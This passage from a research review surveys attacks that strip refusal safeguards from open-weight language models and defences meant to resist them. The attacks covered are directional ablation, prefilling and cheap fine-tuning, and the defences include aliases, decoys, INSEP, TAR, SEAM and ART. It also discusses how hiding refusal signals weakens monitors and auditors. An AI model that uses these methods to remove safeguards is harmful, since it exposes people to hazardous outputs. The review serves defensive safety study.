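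Ablation damaged two of the defended models more than the ordinary ones. When Abu Shairah and colleagues ablated the extended-refusal Llama model, it lost 4.6 points on the knowledge test, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary model. About 11% of the extended-refusal model's responses also became incoherent. This loss of ability is a form of tamper resistance, though the larger of the two Qwen models lost only half a point.

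Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the original releases, not with models given the same amount of training on short refusals. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, such training alone cut ablation's success on Gemma from 93% to 44%, so some of the benefit may come from extra refusal training rather than from longer refusals. The judge also classified responses only as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that wrote the harmless overview and then stopped could have counted as refusing.

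### Aliases and decoys

Other defences preserve the refusal behaviour but try to make its direction harder for an attacker to estimate. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the weights so that a layer writes a small random vector, or alias, in place of the refusal direction. Truong also edits later matrices so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original direction. The model should then refuse as before, while an attacker who compares average activations finds a weaker signal.

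Truong measured refusal with a score that rises with a model's tendency to refuse. Ablation lowered Llama-3-8B's score from about 10 to 5.7 without aliases and 7.8 with them. It lowered Gemma-2-9B's score from about 7 to −16.0 without aliases and −1.3 with them, so ablation still greatly weakened refusal even with aliases. The side effect on school mathematics also varied, with the Llama model losing 1.4 points and the Gemma model falling from 56% to 34%.

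*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a strong artificial signal to the feed-forward layers as a decoy. An attacker who tries to estimate the refusal direction removes the decoy instead and leaves refusal in place. According to Young, this reduced the success rate of an automated weight edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. Young's summary does not cover whether the method makes the model less helpful.

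In a variant called decoy hardening, attackers can still remove refusal, but most of the edited model's answers to hazardous requests are then false. This could frustrate an attacker who can't check the answers. It could also mislead a legitimate researcher whose request resembles a hazardous one, because a false answer, unlike a refusal, gives no warning.

### What happened when others retested the defences

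Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase retrained six published defences and one of their own on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each model with four kinds of weight edit and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 1. The table gives averages across models for the defences discussed here. The last column also includes a fourth weight edit, a variant of single-direction removal.

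| Defence | One direction removed | Several directions removed | Automated search for an edit | Prefilling | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In the retest, refusal feature adversarial training left the models easier to attack, on average, than no defence, the reverse of the original result. The retest used mostly different models and ran each defence with its published default settings, which may not suit those models. But a developer applying the defence to a new model would face the same problem, and Xie and colleagues' poor result with recomputed directions supports the retest's finding.

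Aliases damaged the models, which largely explains why they appear to work much better. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 54% of responses were coherent, and knowledge scores fell from 78% to 66%. On a small Gemma 2 model, only 17% of responses addressed the question. Harm scores alone would not have shown this damage, so Brugere and colleagues also measured coherence, directness and refusals of harmless requests.

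The INSEP defence trains the model to bring its activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together along the difference-in-means direction. Each step concentrates on the requests that are still easiest to separate. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge scores did not fall, and refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5% to 6%. INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models, but these are its developers' own results, and no other group yet has a comparable incentive to find its weaknesses.

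The retest did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusal or decoys, so the good results for those three rest on narrower tests.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows a model has a defence can at least recompute the refusal direction on the defended version. Xie and colleagues, Abu Shairah and colleagues, and Truong all tested this attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried every candidate layer and token position and kept the direction that removed the most refusal without making the model too incoherent. Xie and colleagues tried five ways of computing the direction on Llama 3, including two based on the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. These attacks succeeded on 47% to 93% of requests against the undefended model and on at most 1.3% against DeepRefusal. This is a fairly strong test, but the attacks differed only in how they chose the direction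 to remove.

Attackers can sometimes do better with a direction taken from the original model than with one recomputed on the defended model. Xie and colleagues also tested a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, an earlier defence that disrupts harmful internal states. A direction computed on the defended model worked on only 1.2% of requests, but one taken from the original model worked on 48%. The defence had made the direction harder to estimate without making refusal much harder to remove. Truong recommends aliases only for models whose weights have never been public, because anyone who has the unprotected weights can edit those instead.

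INSEP did better against some informed attackers. With requests from a collection not used to train INSEP, removing the direction from a small Llama model gave a harm score of 0.03, compared with 0.49 without the defence. But the standard version protects only the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose among the last five positions, the worst-case score reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a direction against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended ones.

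All four of their weight edits also begin by estimating directions. The broader edit in Young's comparison does not, and on the newer OLMo model it worked much better than direction-based methods. Young notes that defences built around spoiling the estimate may lose value against methods that don't need it. None of the experiments described here applied that edit to a defended model. DeepRefusal and extended refusal might hold up better than aliases or decoys, because they are meant to change how the model refuses and not only what an attacker can find, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested.

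### What auditors and monitors lose

Defenders also use the difference in means to strengthen refusals and to monitor requests. If a defence hides the direction from attackers, it may also hide it from people trying to check or correct the model.

Brugere and colleagues measured part of this drawback on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Before INSEP training, the activation for a random harmful request lay further along the difference in means than the activation for a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, no better than chance, so a monitor built on that direction would be useless. Estimates of the direction from separate sets of requests also agreed less, and their average cosine similarity fell from 0.99 to about 0.8.

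But a linear classifier that also accounts for how the activations vary still ranked the requests correctly 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy stayed close to that even after six times as much INSEP training. Removing the direction this classifier used did not stop the model from refusing, and the harm score was only 0.04. So a defence can hide refusal from a simple attack while leaving harmful requests easy to detect, which is roughly what a developer would want.

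This result gives auditors only limited reassurance. The harmless requests were mostly ordinary instructions on different subjects from the harmful ones, so the classifier may have been recognising topics. The same direction separated the two sets at the original model's first layer, before the model could have processed much about refusal. A deployed monitor has the much harder task of distinguishing a dangerous chemistry question from a homework question. Detecting a harmful request also does not show whether the model is about to refuse it, or give an operator a direction that would make the model refuse.

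The loss probably differs between defences. Extended refusal is not designed to hide anything, and in Abu Shairah and colleagues' models the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly apart, though closer together than in two of the three original models. Decoys could be worse for outside auditors than a missing signal, because an auditor who finds the decoy may believe that it controls refusal. A developer could tell trusted auditors where the real signal is, but publishing that information with an open-weight model would also help attackers.

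## How much does linear control matter if attackers can fine-tune?

Someone who holds a model's weights does not have to look for a refusal direction. They can fine-tune the model, and a small amount of this further training usually undoes refusal as well. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. This leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small addition to it:

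W' = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Directional ablation is a special case of this formula. Removing the refusal direction r from W's output means setting B to −r and A to rᵀW, which gives a rank-1 adapter. In principle, then, anyone who can train adapters can produce the ablated model and many others. A model that resists ablation may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, although resistance to every kind of fine-tuning would include resistance to ablation.

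### Why a little training undoes refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. By February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft could undo the safeguards of 15 open-weight models by training each on a single request.

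*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation, finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. Forcing its answers to begin with a short refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Ordinary safety training does not push the model to learn more, because the training examples almost never show a harmful answer that stops and turns into a refusal.

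Fine-tuning on harmful answers also changes the first tokens most, since the safe model assigns them the lowest probability. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six training steps raised the attack success rate of a Llama 2 chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%. Developers can make safety training affect later tokens more. A method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th positions 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, which made prefilling less effective.

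Refusal also depends on a small share of the weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing about 3% of the weights of Llama 2 chat models raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while the models kept most of their general ability. Freezing the weights that matter for safety gave little protection against fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Even with about two thirds of the weights frozen, attack success reached 89%, compared with 94% when none were, apparently because training bypassed the original safety mechanism. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, lowering attack success from 53% to 23%.

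More recent work suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on harmless examples, then examined which words the activations at each layer favoured. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 harmless ones. In one Llama model, starting the reply with a refusal phrase lowered attack success from 86% to 35%.

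Guo and colleagues trace the change to the last layers. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the refusal signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model computes the next token directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the signal wherever the change had occurred. Better evidence is that refusal became 11 times as sensitive to small weight changes in one part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

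### Why harmless training erodes safeguards too

Guo and colleagues measured how quickly accidental damage happens. They tested the original chat models and versions with extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, then trained all of them on ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives attack success rates (%) on 330 harmful test requests.

| Model | Extra refusal examples | Before | 100 harmless examples: all weights | 100: adapter | 5,000 harmless examples: all weights | 5,000: adapter |
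|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| | 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| | 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| | 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| | 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra refusal training gave little protection when all the weights could change. Adapters prevented most of the damage early on, but less as the training data grew.

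The Llama model lost more general ability than the researchers suggest when they describe the loss as mild. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples, and this broader decline may partly explain why it refused less. The original Qwen model is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because it lost less than 5 points but then answered 64% of harmful requests.

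The size of the weight change cannot fully explain the drift in safety either. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), random changes as large as those from harmless fine-tuning caused no detectable drift, but the fine-tuning itself did, even when it improved the model at its intended task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during harmless training and found that they moved steadily in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour while the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

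Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a possible explanation for why harmless training would move the weights that way. They argue that training may start out missing the directions that matter for safety, as a random change to billions of weights almost entirely would, but then curve towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, so doubling the training could multiply it by 16. The result holds only early in training, and the main proof assumes a model that starts out perfectly trained for safety. It also relies on the safe model being very sensitive to changes along these directions, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training made their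 model less sensitive almost everywhere.

Another possible cause is particular training examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 939,343 examples from a public training set by how closely the weight change each would cause resembled the change caused by unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the rest. An automated jailbreak's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Using an AI judge that looked for harmful text to remove the same amount of data barely helped, with rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46% respectively. The examples removed by the first method more often included failed program runs and arithmetic told as a story, though Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown these features to be the cause.

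Guo and colleagues used related methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Training on these still produced attack success rates of 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the selected examples did more damage. Choosing data carefully can reduce the harm, but a company still needs to test the finished model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that training a model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on answers people had written. This suggests that unfamiliar content or style causes much of the damage. They also found that repeating one fine-tuning run with only the random seed changed produced models that fulfilled from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, so small differences between studies mean little.

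Linear control can repair some of this accidental damage without retraining. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that moves activations away from the refusal region from fine-tuning that changes the region itself. If the region has not changed much, the original model's refusal direction should still work. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Llama 2 model that others had fine-tuned for medicine. Strengthening the original direction in the medical model's weights cut one automated jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%, while using a direction recomputed from the medical model cut it only to 25%. The medical model already refused all the plain harmful requests in the test, so the repair restored resistance to attack more than basic refusal.

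### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most studies of fine-tuning attacks measure whether a model stops refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) also estimates how dangerous OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could become if a capable attacker trained it for harm. The assumed attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI carried out this attack itself, using its own training methods.

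The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous there.

In biology, they trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed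 about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The retrained model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology comparison, which also included Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But on most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models for harmful use, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.

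Training had much less effect in cybersecurity, which was tested with hacking competition problems and simulated computer networks. Scores on professional-level problems rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the released model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble using tools. Other methods of improving performance added at most four points.

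OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model. o3 itself was below the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk to what other open models already posed. They also warned against considering only this added risk, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much.

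This test is much more demanding than counting refusals, but calling it the "worst case" is an overstatement. The training sets were small, and OpenAI did not try extensive further pretraining, which might have restored some of the biology knowledge it had filtered out. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although outside groups gave feedback.

The comparison is more than a year old. Developers have since released several generations of open-weight models, including the Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 models that Young edited, and o3 is no longer near the frontier. The cybersecurity result is probably the most outdated, because it depended on weaknesses in using tools and carrying out long tasks, where models have improved a great deal. Any one release now adds less risk relative to the open models already available, even as the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small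 open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What each route gives an attacker

Steering and ablation expose only abilities a model already has, while fine-tuning can also add new ones. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. In cybersecurity, where there were no refusals to remove, even expensive training added little. An attacker might get a good part of the biology gain from ablation and a browser, without giving the model specialist training. Nobody tested this on gpt-oss-120b, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating the smaller gpt-oss-20b was less reliable and more damaging than ablating ordinary chat models.

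### The cheapest route

An attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests can choose whichever method is easiest. The cost of attacking a model is then the lowest cost among all the available routes:

attacker's cost = min(c₁, c₂, c₃, …)

Making one route harder raises the effort an attack requires, but only until another route becomes the easiest. The next table illustrates this with invented figures. The third route is switching to another open-weight model with weaker safeguards, and its figure represents the inconvenience and any loss of ability.

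| Route (all costs invented) | No defence | Ablation made harder | Ablation and fine-tuning made harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | $20 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fine-tuning | $100 | $100 | $3,000 |
| Switching to another model | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Attacker's cost | $20 | $100 | $400 |

The first defence makes ablation 250 times as expensive but raises the attacker's cost by only $80. Adding the second raises it by another $300. Further hardening of this model then achieves nothing. Wei and colleagues used similar reasoning to defend publishing their work, saying that publication did not make attacks much cheaper because fine-tuning was already cheap. OpenAI's comparison with other open models also depends on this reasoning, since a release adds little risk if attackers already have an equally capable alternative.

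The first two routes are both cheap. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Arditi and colleagues' ablation edit cost less than $5 and an early fine-tuning attack cost less than $200. A defence against ablation alone would therefore do very little to stop someone willing to spend $200.

However, the dollar cost of an attack doesn't measure its speed, the skill it requires or how well the model works afterwards. Ablation takes little knowledge of training and usually leaves a chat model's ability almost intact. Careless fine-tuning can do much more damage, as the 14-point fall in the Llama model's knowledge score shows, though that training was not an attempt to remove refusals. A defence that leaves attackers only fine-tuning may therefore stop those who lack the patience or skill to fine-tune well. It may also leave some with a worse model, which matters if they need correct answers to difficult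 technical questions.

This reply works best for the first attack on a new model. OpenAI's researchers removed refusals without losing general ability, so a skilled attacker doesn't have to settle for a less capable model. Once one publishes an altered copy, anyone can download it without knowing how to fine-tune. To make a lasting difference, a defence must withstand both linear edits and fine-tuning by the most capable person willing to share the result. Researchers have built safeguards meant to do this, and benchmarks such as TamperBench test them.

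## Do safeguards designed to survive tampering hold up in tests?

Safeguards designed to survive tampering mostly fail in tests. Their developers have reported large gains, but when outside researchers searched for the best attack on each model, they got nearly all the models to answer harmful requests without losing much ability. Some safeguards help against weak or accidental tampering. TAR, one of the best known, also does slightly better than the others against strong attacks, but it makes the model much less capable.

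### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against repeated attacks so that it learns to withstand them. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. They make a temporary copy, fine-tune it on harmful material and measure how harmful it has become. They then adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would do less harm, discard the copy and repeat the process with other attacks.

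The method looks for weights θ that do the following:

minimise λ₁·E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂·R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H measures how harmful the attacked model is, and E averages this over the attacks. R rises when the unattacked model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its activations on that text move away from their earlier values. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving ability. TAR minimises the harmfulness of the model after an attack, whereas ordinary safety training would minimise H(θ), the harmfulness of the model as released.

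Working out exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attacked copy requires a lot of computation, because the attack consists of many training steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so a correction that would improve the attacked copy can be applied directly to the original. This is only an approximation, since a real attack on the corrected model would change the weights differently.

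The choice of H matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier approach, which was to raise the model's error on harmful text as much as possible. The error jumped in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would still have succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions over many possible next words, which eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the run. For refusal, they used a measure that favours refusals over harmful answers.

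The table shows the researchers' own results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The first three rows give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing would score 25%. The last row gives the attack success rate. The researchers measured general ability before the attacks, using accuracy on other subjects for the first three rows and a conversation score out of 10 for the last.

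| Safeguard | Undefended, after attack | TAR, after attack | Ability, undefended | Ability with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry knowledge | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Refusal | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 | 6.3 |

TAR was much better at suppressing knowledge than at preserving the model's refusals. Across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the defended model answered almost two thirds of harmful requests on average.

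The averages also make the knowledge results look better than they are. Of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, most left accuracy near 25%, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, close to the undefended model's score. A real attacker can keep the version that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied with the type of fine-tuning and depended on which attacks they had simulated during training.

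### Making harmful training damage the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) present SEAM, a method intended to ensure that training a model on harmful answers ruins it. Otherwise, the model should remain useful and open to harmless fine-tuning.

SEAM trains a model so that further training on harmful answers also makes it worse at giving useful ones. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training examples. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and useful answers point in opposing directions, so a step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises it on useful ones.

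Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient of its loss was g₁ = (−2, 1) on harmful answers and g₂ = (2, 1) on useful answers. An attacker's training step of −0.1·g₁ changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1). The loss on harmful answers changes by about −2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5, so the model gets better at them. The loss on useful answers changes by about 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.3, so the model gets worse at those. If g₂ had also been (−2, 1), the same step would have made the model better at both.

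The full objective has three parts:

minimise U + α·P + β·cos(g₁, g₂)

The last part is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. Lowering U makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker starts further from the goal and has to take more steps, each of which damages the model further. P is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and it keeps U from ruining the model before any attack. α and β set the balance between the three parts. Minimising the cosine directly would take too much computation for a large model, so Wang, Zhu and Wang estimate the necessary change by recomputing the gradients after a tiny shift in the weights.

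The SEAM paper describes the result as a no-win situation for attackers. In its tests, light fine-tuning left the model safe, while heavy fine-tuning made it harmful only by making it useless. But SEAM trains the gradients to oppose each other at the released weights and for particular examples. They may not still do so once an attacker has moved the weights some distance. The defense also needs a training step to trigger it, so it offers no obvious protection against someone who changes the model in another way.

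Two older defences work on activations instead. Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations for harmful inputs become perpendicular to what they were before, which disrupts harmful answers. Representation noising trains a model to make its activations for harmful material look like random noise. Neither did well in the refusal comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues. After fine-tuning attacks, the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers answered 84.8% of harmful requests, more than the undefended model did. Representation noising was tested on an older model, Llama 2, which answered 74.5%.

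### Searching for the worst case

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. The models in the main set had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two kinds of tampering are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which represents accidental damage. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, and one alters its activations while it runs.

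For each combination of model and threat, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They kept the highest score from trials in which the model retained at least 90% of its original result on a broad knowledge test. For a model that started at 45%, the cutoff would be 40.5%.

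This cap matters because a damaged model can comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, the attack that produced the highest harm score for Qwen3-8B also cut the model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 for every model. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. All six kinds of harmful fine-tuning were effective, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. The activation attack did less damage to the larger models.

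Some of the 21 models are raw pretrained models, for which a high score is little evidence about safeguards. The score also depends on competence, not just willingness. The chat versions of Llama 3 usually scored higher after tampering than the raw versions, even though both refused about equally often, because the chat versions wrote better answers. Taking the maximum over many trials picks up some lucky results, but luck alone can't plausibly explain scores this high in all 21 models.

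Five of the models were copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with published defences built in. One used Yu and colleagues' refusal feature adversarial training, and another used circuit breakers. The defences generally did not reduce harmfulness after tampering. One that extends circuit breakers lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under malicious attack the model scored 0.85, the same as without a defence.

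TAR reduced the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the requested answer format accounted for 0.08 of that gap, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. A developer could make misuse harder to about the same degree by releasing a weaker model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommend. On two of the models, four defences left average harm under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 but still left average harm at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models.

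The defences did better against weaker attacks. In one experiment, the researchers limited the attacker to a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and they tuned the defences to resist it. A defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama 3 model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama chat model. Tuning the defences usually reduced the loss of ability too. Against a full-strength attack, though, all of these models had a harm score of at least 0.82.

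The weaker test is still relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on data it hasn't fully checked, or a provider that limits what customers can do through its fine-tuning service. It is much less relevant to an attacker with the weights, who can use as much harmful data as they like.

In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no safer. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion one 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, where higher scores are less safe. None of these models is among the newest, and the study covers only safeguards based on refusal, not those that keep a model from learning dangerous material.

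### Tampering that needs no training

None of the nine threats in TamperBench removes a refusal direction. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM against this method, called directional ablation, and against prefilling. Neither attack involves training. They raised success rates on the defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests.

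TAR and SEAM are both built on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. An attacker who only needs to remove refusals can skip that step, and so does not trigger SEAM's trap. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with SEAM, one ablation edit lowered the score on a broad knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Both defences also lowered the score before any attack, from 68.0% for the undefended model to 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR.

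The highest success rates need careful reading, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edits to each model and counted a request as answered if any edited version answered it. For HarmBench, one of the three sets, the next table shows how the share of requests answered by the 8-billion-parameter models grew with the number of randomly chosen edits.

| Defence | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | All 96 edits |
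|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 5% | 22% | 36% | 56% | 93% |
| TAR | 30% | 52% | 59% | 66% | 77% |

A randomly chosen edit got the SEAM model to answer 5% of the requests, and at least one of 96 edits worked on 93% of them. The 93% doesn't mean that a single edit can make the model answer nearly everything, because even a low success rate adds up over 96 attempts. If every edit had an independent 5% chance of success on each request, at least one of the 96 would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁶).

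But 5% underestimates the threat, because an attacker would choose a good edit rather than a random one. Someone who wants an answer to a single question could also try many edits and read the replies, as long as they can recognise a good answer. TAR looks better than SEAM when all 96 edits count, but much worse with one random edit.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. TAR's HarmBench rate under ablation is 33% in the main results but 77% in the table of repeated edits, and the October 2026 version still contains both. For another set of requests, the two figures are 62% and 68%. Ablation weakens both defences whichever figures are correct, but the size of its effect on TAR is uncertain.

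*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) similarly found that attacks requiring fewer resources than fine-tuning substantially increased harmful responses. It tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, a small model that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One family of attacks combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the models' activations.

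Kuo and colleagues' remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies the idea behind TAR to linear edits. During training, ART removes a refusal direction from a temporary copy of the model, choosing the layer where the removal most increases the probability of harmful answers. It then adjusts the original so that the edited copy gets worse at producing those answers. A second part of the objective preserves the model's acceptable answers.

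The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with different defences.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made ablation less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning, while TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against ablation. Combining them gave the best overall protection, but two thirds of the harmful requests still succeeded after ablation. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART alone lowered ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

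Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the ART training light and present it as a first attempt. Its results look worse than DeepRefusal's, but the two studies used different attacks and counted results differently.

### Measuring resistance throughout an attack

A test that looks only at the start and end of an attack cannot tell a safeguard that fails immediately from one that holds for most of the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measured each model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. They multiplied two numbers at each point:

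resistance(t) = safety(t) × ability(t)

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve, scaled here to give an average over the run.

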